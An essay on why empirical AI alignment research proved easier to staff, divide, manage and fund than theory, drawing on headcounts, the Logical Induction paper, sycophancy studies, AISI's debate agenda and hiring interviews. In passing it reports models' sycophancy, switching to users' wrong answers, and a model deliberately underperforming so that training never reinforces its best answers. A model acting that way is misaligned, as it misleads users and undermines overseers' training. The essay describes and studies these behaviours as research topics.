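# Why empirical alignment work proved easier to staff, manage and fund than theory

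## Empirical and theoretical alignment work, and the shift between them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. It began in the 2000s, mostly as mathematics and philosophy. A handful of people, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to work out on paper how an ideally rational machine would reason and choose, and what could keep it safe. Today most people in the field run experiments on trained machine-learning models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

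The usual explanation for this change is that capable models arrived and researchers began to learn from experiments on them. Other reasons concern how research groups are staffed, managed and funded. Whoever builds or funds a group has to divide the work, choose people and get them started, judge their progress, find money, and retain staff. Most of these tasks look easier in an experimental group than in a theory group.

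### One project of each kind

Empirical alignment work is alignment research whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained machine-learning models. For example, an experimenter can measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users by agreeing with their mistakes, using a thousand factual questions with known answers. The experimenter asks the model each question twice, once plainly and once with a remark in which the user guesses a wrong answer. If the model gets 800 questions right in the plain version and switches to the user's wrong answer on 200 of those, its sycophancy rate on this test is 200/800, or 25%. The experimenter can then repeat the test on another model, with a user who claims to be a professor, or after training meant to eliminate sycophancy. The amount of work in each repetition is known in advance, and each produces a number that can be compared with the first.

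Theoretical alignment work is alignment research that mainly produces definitions, arguments, theorems or algorithms analysed on paper. One example is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi already determines whether the claim is true, and standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows and 0 to every contradiction. Someone who cannot compute the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of one in ten, but the standard theory does not allow that answer. Alignment theorists cared about this problem because a machine that reasons about other programs, or about its own future calculations, constantly faces the same kind of uncertainty.

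Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution in the 2016 MIRI paper *Logical Induction*. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each statement φ, and a share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A "trader" is any strategy for buying and selling at these prices that a computer can work out in polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "reasonably fast". Their criterion is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This implies, among other things, that each statement's price converges over time. It also implies that if no fast method can predict the digits of pi, the prices of claims that a particular far-off digit is, say, 7 approach 1/10. The paper also gives an algorithm that provably meets the criterion but is far too slow to use.

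Most of the difficulty in a project like this is finding the right condition. Until someone finds it, there is little work to give a colleague and no table of results to show how far along the project is.

### Agent foundations and the rest of theory

*Logical Induction* belongs to agent foundations, the branch of theoretical alignment work that studies what ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal-directedness are. In its yearly catalogue of the field's research agendas, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research describes the aim as "philosophical clarity and mathematical formalizations" of notions such as agency, optimization and abstraction. The year's work it lists includes Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*.

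The distinction between "theory" and "agent foundations", terms people often use interchangeably, matters for staffing because a good deal of alignment theory borrows from an established discipline. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, researchers use complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to look for what Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety procedure would meet its specification in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, wants methods that reason about a neural network's structure to predict the distribution of its outputs, with a certificate that the prediction is at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on many samples. Both goals are ambitious, but a complexity theorist can start work from the problem statement.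 Universities train complexity theorists, and others in the field can check their proofs.

Agent foundations has no comparable supply of graduates and no agreed list of open problems, and part of the job is deciding which questions are well posed. An argument that theory is hard to staff may therefore be right about agent foundations but wrong about the work at AISI. Some agendas fall between the two. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy takes up the agent-foundations question of what an agent is and answers it with theorems in the style of learning theory.

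Other projects mix theory with experiment. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human or a weaker model decides between them. It is a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. Arb Research's list of 2025 work on debate includes theoretical work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving on a new protocol, and a study by Salman Rahman and colleagues of whether AI debate helps people assess controversial claims. The research organization Timaeus uses an existing mathematical theory of learning to study how structure forms inside real networks during training. Any headcount has to classify the people on such projects as theoretical or empirical researchers, and the choice is partly arbitrary.

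### How many people do which

Stephen McAleese gives the most detailed count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, with two half-time researchers counting as one FTE. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), estimated about 300.

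For the 2025 figure, McAleese listed every technical safety organization he could find, 67 of them active, and gave each one category and one FTE estimate. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Adding up his table by category gives the following.

| Category | FTEs, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) |
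| Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluations | 100 | AISI (50), METR (31) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| ARC's theoretical research | 4 | ARC (4) |
| Everything else | 98 | David Krueger's group (15) |
| Total | 604 | |

He describes the miscellaneous category as mostly empirical. The two categories that are theoretical by name have 12 of the 604 FTEs, or 2%. The last row also includes Vincent Conitzer's group, which has 8 FTEs and works on game theory for AI systems that deal with one another. Counting the whole group as theory raises the share to about 3%.

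In the same table, organizations founded in 2021 or later account for 470 of the 604 FTEs, and only 10 of those 470 are at ARC or in agent foundations. McAleese lists MIRI's technical side, at 10 FTEs, as closed in 2024, and includes MIRI among non-technical groups as an advocacy organization. The closure reduced his figure for agent foundations from 18 FTEs to 8.

Arb Research sorted the field by research agenda, so one organization can appear under several headings. The largest agenda, which the review calls iterative alignment, has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". This is the work the companies' post-training teams do, adjusting models by optimizing their outputs. Work on detecting concepts such as deception in a model's internal activity has 50–100 FTEs, tracing a model's behavior back to particular training examples has 30–60, and making models forget dangerous knowledge has 10–50.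 The theory agendas are an order of magnitude smaller. Asymptotic guarantees have 5–10 FTEs, ARC's approach has 1–10, the study of natural abstractions (whether different minds arrive at the same concepts) has 1–10, and Kosoy's agenda has 3.

For the eight theory agendas with a figure, the upper ends of these ranges sum to 73. Adding the ranges doesn't give a reliable headcount, because the same people appear under several headings. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, offered its staffing estimates only as a possibly reasonable proxy. Agent foundations proper has an entry but no estimate.

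### What the counts miss

The doubling since 2022 is less certain than it looks. The 300 in McAleese's 2022 post included about 80 people outside the listed organizations: independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 table has no such row, though it names a couple of individuals. It also includes organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. The first difference understates growth and the second overstates it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The field clearly grew a great deal, though. Arb Research's *Methodology* page puts growth at around 20% a year, and the curve McAleese fitted to his FTEs gives 21%.

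His figures for earlier years are even less reliable. The 2025 model gives every organization its present size from its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The model yields about 50 FTEs for 2015, but a reader who was around then guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. The table therefore cannot show what share of the field did theory ten years ago. For that one has to rely on people's impressions, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's in his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He put the field at 300 researchers and complained that many of them were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He was arguing for more work on the core difficulties of aligning superhuman systems and had no reason to understate the problem, but his complaint would seem odd if made about the field in 2025.

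The present total is probably too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went upward, and inferred that he might be missing a further 50–100% of the field at any given time. McAleese attributed part of the revision to a change in his model. Much of the difficulty is in counting staff at large companies, who may work on safety only some of the time and do not always publish. The count also gives each organization a single label, so all 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for scalable alignment, control, evaluations and the model's character, among others.

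Headcounts can also miss theorists, who often work alone or in twos and threes, outside any organization that a headcount would include. Theorists inside a large company are counted under the company's category. Arb Research concedes that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", things that people can already write a paper about. But even if the true number of theorists were five times the 12 in McAleese's table, and he had missed nobody else, theory would still be about 9% of the field.

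A different objection is that "technical AI safety" is wider than alignment. It includes tests of dangerous capabilities, security, and even training programs such as MATS, which has 20 FTEs in the table. In *PSA*, a short post from June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and, with less certainty, a newly announced group called Sequent. Theory makes up a much larger share of the work on this count, because it excludes most experimental work. One commenter thought the definition too strict and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including those who study the honesty, oversight and internal mechanisms of existing models. The disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, which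 a headcount can't settle.

Nobody seems to have published an organization-by-organization count for 2026. If McAleese's total grew by 20%, it would reach roughly 725 late in the year, but this is only an extrapolation. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, but she was comparing them with the companies' other staff and did not separate experimental from theoretical work.

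### Four reasons in the labor, and a rival

Four features of the work could have tilted the field toward experiments. They concern hiring, managing, judging or paying people, not which research is scientifically better.

- Experiments divide: ten people can test ten models or ten remedies at once, whereas in much theoretical work each step has to wait for the one before.
- A supervisor can give a newcomer a scoped project, with a stated question, method, end point and expected duration, before the newcomer knows the whole field.
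- Outsiders can recognise and compare experimental results at low cost, while even a willing funder may struggle to judge theory, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did when it reviewed MIRI.
- AI companies pay for the skills that experiments on models require, so a researcher can enter alignment without staking a whole career on it.

McAleese noted in 2022 that extra researchers help more if large problems can be split among separate teams.

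The rival explanation is that large language models made experiments informative. A commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post said theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the way companies now build AI. According to the commenter, people five years earlier assumed that human-level AI would require deep insight into intelligence, and hoped that the same insight would show how to steer it, but developers then got most of the way to human-level AI with computing power, data and trial and error. Another commenter replied that many theorists had never made that assumption. He quoted his own argument, made ten years before, that alignment research should concentrate on AI built without any new ideas about how intelligence works. He also pointed out that ARC intends its methods for language models.

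The two explanations are hard to distinguish by timing because both depend on having capable models to test. Before those models existed, supervisors had far fewer well-defined experiments to assign, and companies had less reason to compete to hire people who could run them.

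## Dividing a research question among several people

To divide one question among several people, a research lead must first list the parts of the project and mark which ones depend on results from another. The lead can then assign the independent parts and fix the interfaces between them, meaning the exact form in which each person hands over work. An interface can be a file format in an experiment or the statement of a lemma in mathematics. As long as it stays fixed, the people on either side need to know little about each other's methods.

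### A flattery study in five parts

The sycophancy experiment described earlier is easy to divide among several people. Suppose the lead wants to know which models switch to a user's wrong answer, and which stage of training makes them do it. The group first has to agree on what counts as a switch and on a format for the questions. Each question gets a number, a plain version, a version with the user's wrong guess, and the correct answer. They can then divide the work as follows.

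| Part | What it needs first | How to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The agreed format | By subject |
| Model runs | A first batch of questions | By model |
| Grading | A sample of answers | By batch, with some overlap to check that graders agree |
| Training variants | Nothing, until it is time to test them | By training stage or remedy |
| Analysis | Graded answers | By hypothesis |

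Nobody has to wait for a whole part of the work to be finished. Fifty finished questions are enough to start running models, and the analyst can write the code using made-up scores.

Real studies have much the same structure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants for four kinds of sycophancy. In one test they asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with or without a hint that the user liked the text. In another they asked the assistant whether it was sure of its answers to questions from five existing datasets. In a third they added a user's tentative guess to a question, and for the fourth they wrote 300 prompts that credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. Each test had its own material and grading method, and none depended on another's results. For example, GPT-4 compared the tone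 of the comments, while a simple text search found the wrong poet's name.

Another part of the study used 15,000 pairs of responses that people had already ranked. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. This analysis didn't need the tests either. Only the experiments on how sycophancy changes under further optimization needed a way to measure it first.

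Later researchers have expanded individual parts. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covers 106 language models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) focused on training variants, testing 13 saved versions of models from five families. They found that abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) paired 4,950 prompts with 275 personas on each of 13 models, about 17.7 million combinations, and used keyword matching for grading because human graders would have cost too much.

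An existing test saves a group some of the work of agreeing on interfaces. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three published sycophancy tests across the stages of training and expressed every score as a proportion.

### A theory problem whose definition keeps changing

Suppose four people are looking for a definition of good probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, and nobody has yet thought of the market criterion in *Logical Induction*. The lead proposes that the reasoner's probability for each statement must converge over time, and that the limits must obey the laws of probability. One colleague looks for an algorithm that meets this definition, another works out what it implies about the digits of pi, and the third studies statements that refer to the reasoner's own probabilities.

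The colleague working on pi soon finds that the definition is too weak. A reasoner's probabilities would still converge even if it gave every far-off digit a 0.9 probability of being 7 and corrected each mistake only after computing the digit. The lead therefore also requires the reasoner to give accurate probabilities to easily checked statements right away, which rules out the first colleague's algorithm.

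Then the colleague studying self-reference considers the sentence "the probability I assign to this sentence today is below one half". If the reasoner assigns less than one half, the sentence is true, and otherwise it is false, so no reasoner can get it right that day. The lead has to weaken the new requirement, and any theorem about pi that relied on the strong form needs a new proof. Changing a definition can therefore undo colleagues' work, whether algorithms built to satisfy a weaker version or conclusions drawn from a stronger one.

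If a proof takes three months and the definition changes every two, three colleagues working from that definition may finish nothing they can use. Some of their work still helps, because their counterexamples improved the definition and some proof techniques survive a change. But none of them can safely ignore what the others are doing.

### What extra people add

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the gain from adding people. Let *s* be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and assume that *n* people can split the rest evenly. A project that takes one person one unit of time then takes the group s + (1 − s)/n, so the speed-up is

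1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose the flattery study takes 20 person-weeks, including two serial weeks, one to agree on definitions and one to assemble the results. Then s = 0.1, and six people finish in 2 + 18/6 = 5 weeks, a speed-up of 4.0. If the theory project also takes 20 person-weeks but 14 of them go into finding the definition, s = 0.7. Six people then need 14 + 6/6 = 15 weeks, a speed-up of 1.33. Even with unlimited people, the speed-up can't exceed 10 in the flattery study or 1.43 in the theory project. These shares are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for real alignment projects.

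The formula also leaves out the time people spend talking to each other. A group of *n* people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six people and 190 for twenty. Suppose every pair has to talk, and each person spends 2% of their working time talking to each colleague.

| People | Pairs | Speed-up at s = 0.1 | After talking | Speed-up at s = 0.7 | After talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.78 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
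| 4 | 6 | 3.08 | 2.89 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 15 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 14 | 91 | 6.09 | 4.50 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 190 | 6.90 | 4.28 | 1.40 | 0.87 |

On these assumptions, the theory project goes fastest with four people, and twenty would take longer than one person working alone. The flattery study keeps getting faster until the group has about fourteen people. It would probably do better than in the table, because people who share a fixed format don't all have to talk to one another.

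### Serial labor in alignment as a whole

Nate Soares of MIRI applied the same distinction to the whole field. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. This serial work is only a tenth of the labor, but it determines how soon the problem can be solved. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all the parallelizable work.

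Soares's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how present models behave is more parallelizable, and work that needs the right concepts is more serial. The forum thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* begins from this distinction and is a request to readers for ways to parallelize serial work. It repeats his examples of such work, which are Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

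One way to divide a theoretical question is to have many theorists try different approaches. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding the right framework, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. But if each attempt takes ten years, adding theorists doesn't shorten the wait. It also improves the odds less if they all learned the same framework and share its mistakes.

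Soares's numbers are illustrative, and he doesn't measure how much alignment work is serial. His historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where long serial stretches are expected, while engineering is usually easier to divide among several people. His conclusion therefore depends on alignment still lacking its basic concepts, a claim many experimenters would dispute.

### Team size in the rest of science

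If theory is harder to divide, we would expect theorists to work in smaller teams, and they generally do. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* counted authors on papers from 1995 to 1999. The mean was 1.99 in theoretical high-energy physics, 3.35 in astrophysics, 3.75 in biomedicine, and 8.96 in a database that mixed theoretical and experimental high-energy physics. According to *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019), the rare theoretical physics papers with many authors are mostly collections of separate contributions.

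The same pattern appears within mathematics. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) reports averages of fewer than two authors per paper in fields such as algebraic geometry and topology, and more than 2.5 in numerical work and statistics. But it notes that customs also differ, and that supervisors in some fields put their names on their students' papers more often than in others.

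Author counts have also become a worse guide to how people divide work. Contaldi (2026) found that the average number of authors on new mathematics preprints fell from 2.33 to 2.09 between September 2025 and September 2026, while the share with a single author rose from 29% to 37%. This shift followed the release of AI models that can work on their own for long stretches, and it did not occur in experimental particle physics. When a mathematician gives parts of a problem to AI agents, the author list doesn't show that the work was divided.

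Small teams may also produce a different kind of result. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects using an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high, or "disruptive", if later papers cite it without citing its references, and low, or "developmental", if they cite both. In their earlier preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write one that ranked among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers that the same author wrote on teams of different sizes.

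This could be a reason to fund small theory groups. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans recommended funding many small, largely disconnected efforts. However, the pattern had consistent exceptions in engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals, so it missed much machine-learning research.

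The finding is now in dispute. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, pointed out that larger teams cite more references. A longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper citing the work will also cite one of its references, which lowers the disruption index for reasons unrelated to the research. When they deleted references at random until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identified prize-winning papers far better than the old index.

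Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that almost every important paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. A reference can pull the average below zero only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself, and most references have too few. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that were developmental under the old index, 106 were disruptive under the new measure. The three also used 9.4 million articles to compare papers with the same number of references, and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

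The reply makes a good case against the new measure, but it doesn't fully explain why deleting references reversed the original result. The sign of the effect is too uncertain to guide decisions about staffing a theory group. Neither side has shown that changing the size of a project's team would change what the project discovers.

### Author counts on alignment papers

The alignment papers named so far show a smaller difference in team size between empirical and theoretical work than one might expect. Sharma and colleagues' paper has 19 authors, but it marks only the first and last groups of names as core contributors. Yao and colleagues' paper has five authors, as does *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a study of excessive praise. *Logical Induction* also has five.

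Shorter theory papers often have one or two authors. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, cites a 2025 paper by Eric Neyman alone and two-author papers by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, and Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy. The examples here are few and not a representative sample, but they suggest that the largest author lists come from AI companies, where colleagues can contribute to part of a study, and that an ordinary academic experiment needs only a few more people than a theory paper.

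### Turning an alignment proposal into separate problems

The UK's AISI has made the most systematic attempt to divide alignment theory. Its method, described in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The team writes down a headline claim, such as that a model is safe to use on a certain range of problems. It then breaks this into the smaller claims it depends on, and keeps dividing those until it reaches statements that someone could prove or evaluations that someone could run. The result is a sketch with gaps, and the team looks for specialists to fill them.

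For debate between two AI systems, the UK AISI alignment team's research agenda lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly once people are using them.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety in the intended use.

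Studying what the game rewards takes different skills from studying whether training reaches good play. Complexity theorists can do the first, while learning theorists and experimenters do the second. Training might fail to reach good play if, for example, a model avoids trying its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

The sketch can also supply the fixed interface that theory projects often lack. One of AISI's gaps is the lack of a method for finding inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would misbehave. Researchers who study models' internal workings can look for such a method, while those improving debate assume that one exists. Mathematicians make the same kind of assumption when they prove a theorem that depends on an unproved lemma.

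AISI's complexity-theory list includes ten subproblems on improving debate. One concerns an existing proof about a recent debate protocol. The proof relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. A complexity theorist could work on this without studying the other nine or deciding whether debate is a good idea.

The agenda describes most of its questions as "parallelizable and modular", and estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. AISI supports this work with grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Specialists new to alignment would still need mentors who know the field, and such mentors are scarce.

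The claim is probably right about the narrow questions but too strong for the list as a whole. By the agenda's own account, many entries are not yet concrete enough to work on. Some call for a definition, such as a definition of honesty. Others depend on each other more than the word "modular" suggests. One subproblem is to determine whether the protocol uses the right notion of stability (roughly, that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the final answer). Several others are to prove theorems about stability. If someone finds a better notion, the people proving those theorems may have to start again.

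A reader of the agenda raised a related worry about its aim of protecting debate from systematic human error, asking which errors wouldn't be systematic in a detailed enough model of people. The reader also suggested that some concepts might be too broad to define before applying them. A member of the team replied that one could instead assume people are wrong on a small, unknown fraction of questions, and look for a protocol that detects when those errors could reverse the result. A specialist can work on this narrower problem, though it still requires a large assumption about people.

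Somebody has to narrow the research question before the work can be divided. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that the field's core concepts are fuzzy and its definitions unfinished. He argued that experts from other fields need well-posed problems, and that sharpening the important questions is itself valuable research.

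### When mathematics divides

Mathematical work can be divided as finely as any experiment if the questions are precise enough. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration on simple algebraic laws about an operation that combines two elements of a set into one. An example is x∘y = y∘x, which holds when the order of the elements makes no difference. The participants asked whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws implies each of the others, which made 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 separate questions.

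To settle whether one law implied another, a contributor supplied either a proof or an example that obeyed the first law but broke the second. Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, then checked the result. Contributors could therefore use a stranger's result without reading the proof or trusting the person. They settled every question, most of them quickly with automated methods, though the hardest took months and required new constructions.

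Lean let more people work on the project than conversation and manual checking would have allowed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that technology can change how much research effort a field can use at once. But Tao chose the problem to test large-scale collaboration. It consisted of 22 million yes-or-no questions, and most mathematical problems don't come already divided in this way.

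Experiments become hard to divide when researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls research on AI sycophancy "conceptually fragmented". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers count agreement with false claims, while others count support for a user's political opinions or for the user's side in a personal quarrel. Two groups that measure different things can't simply pool their results. Measuring sycophancy also takes preparation when there is no right answer for a model to abandon. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports four studies conducted to develop and validate a questionnaire for this purpose.

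How easily people can divide the work depends on how precise the problem is, not on whether they solve it with experiments or proofs. In *Logical Induction*, the work of finding the criterion was hard to share, but once Garrabrant and his colleagues had it, they could prove many of its consequences separately, each by describing a trader that would profit if the consequence failed. Experimenters have an advantage because they can often start with a rough definition, such as how often a model switches its answer, and still learn something even if they revise it later.

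## Choosing whom to hire

After dividing a question into parts, a research lead works out which role the group lacks and how many people could fill it, then picks a test that separates good candidates from the rest. How much effort to put into the test depends on how much harm a wrong hire would do.

Most of the public evidence on how alignment groups decide whom to hire comes from MATS, a program that places newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. The interviews took place in the winter and spring of 2024 and lasted from 30 minutes to two hours. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 people, mostly team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers,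 and included more policy organizations.

Neither study is a statistical survey. The 2024 write-up blends the views of anonymous interviewees into a consensus, so readers usually can't tell how many people held a given opinion. MATS chose the organizations for the 2025 interviews based on its own understanding of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also has a stake in the answers because it trains the people these employers hire.

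### Which role is missing

yams and colleagues sort researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Their main example is Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Connectors originate research directions, and choose experiments according to their own ideas of how AI might go wrong. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is one of the examples. Amplifiers understand the technical work but are most useful managing people and projects. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

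An Iterator needs judgment as well as speed. In an interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Jacob Haimes passed on a friend's complaint that the field was training paralegals instead of lawyers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, answered that Iterators form their own hypotheses and have research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well without constant guidance. He said they use that taste within an existing framework, and gave as an example his own doctoral work in quantum physics, which extended established theories without inventing any.

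In early 2024 employers wanted the following.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical groups (under 10 FTEs) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical groups (10–30 FTEs) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The last row gives the preferences of people who fund independent researchers. Academic labs, which aren't in the table, also wanted Iterators most but valued Connectors more than the companies or small groups did.

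The companies had a backlog of experiments, and questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. According to one of the 2024 study's authors, many interviewees asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager. The author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can rank managers first and still need far fewer managers than Iterators. The table therefore shows which vacancy is most urgent more reliably than how many people of each type the field could use.

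Small groups wanted few Connectors because most such groups exist to pursue the idea of a founder who is already one. Suppose a founder has planned 12 experiments and employs three people, who can each run one per quarter. The experiments will take four quarters. Hiring a fourth person to run experiments reduces that to three. If the founder instead hires a second Connector, who adds six experiments for others to run, the work will take six quarters, and the two may disagree about which experiments to run first. One interviewee said that a newcomer's ideas would have to be really good, because there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't. Most groups would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record.

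Kidd heard much the same from lab heads, who said they had too many ideas and too few people to carry them out. He asked those who think all the existing ideas are bad how they would recognise a good one. The question is reasonable, but even if they can't answer it, the existing ideas may not be good enough.

A reader of the 2024 study made the more damaging point that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Every group could have all the Connectors it can use while the field lacks people to start new groups. Kidd replied that the study had deliberately said little about founders. Its table shows what existing employers would have paid for, so it leaves out the needs of theory institutes that nobody has founded.

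### Connectors and theorists

Connectors are not the same as theorists. Most of them know how to design and run experiments, according to yams and colleagues. In a footnote, the researchers limit their study to technical research on current and future AI paradigms, with a preference for theory that has a strong experimental basis. They add that there were few openings for theorists whose work doesn't build on the way companies now make AI. The study therefore provides almost no direct evidence of what a group like ARC, or the former research side of MIRI, looks for in a hire.

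It does show that employers in early 2024 had few places for people whose main contribution was a new way of framing the problem, and that such people were hard to identify. Both findings matter a good deal for agent foundations, where nearly everyone has to frame problems and so needs some of a Connector's skill.

The founder of a theory group with a settled framework, by contrast, can use someone who proves the next lemma, and that person resembles Kidd's description of an Iterator more than a Connector. The complexity-theory problems that the UK's AISI has published call mainly for people like this. For such a group, the demand for Iterators doesn't count against theory.

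### How large the pool is

Universities, companies and coding bootcamps already train people who could become Iterators, though yams and colleagues found that an outsider may still need six months or more of preparation. Employers can be flexible about candidates' backgrounds. Anthropic tells applicants to its Fellows program, which funds four months of mentored research, that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or prior experience in machine learning. Past fellows came from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

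According to the 2024 study, hiring a Connector from outside the field was nearly impossible. People learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in conversation with experts who have little time. Yet many inexperienced people wanted the job, and more aspiring Connectors applied to MATS and similar programs than employers wanted to hire. A lead who advertises for a Connector can therefore expect many applicants but few suitable ones, so screening takes a lot of time.

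Amplifiers are plentiful in the wider economy but scarce among people who know the field. According to the event page for BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract only a few. Theory groups are mostly unaffected by this shortage. The 2024 interviewees needed Amplifiers once their groups approached 20 people, and groups of fewer than ten usually had enough management skill among their founders.

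A theory group can recruit complexity theorists from universities, but if it wants people with experience in agent foundations, it has to recruit from the eight FTEs in McAleese's count or from those who have left for other work. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, and a theory group would find it hard to recruit him back.

### How to tell the candidates apart

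A lead can combine several methods of selection.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | How much someone has produced | Judging quality still takes an expert |
| Timed programming test | Speed and accuracy | AI can do many of these tests |
| Ten-hour research task | Whether someone can form and test a hypothesis | Takes a lot of the candidate's time |
| Weeks of conversation with several experts | Judgment about research directions | Takes a lot of the experts' time |
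| Reference from a known researcher | How someone worked on a real project | Favors people who already have contacts |
| Four-week work trial | How someone works in this particular group | Produces little research |

For Iterators, yams and colleagues recommended the first two. They wrote that if two postdocs have spent equal time in academia and their work is of the same quality, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions is the better Iterator. Likewise, if two people get the same score on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, the faster one is stronger. Applying the first rule still requires someone to read the papers and judge whether their quality is the same.

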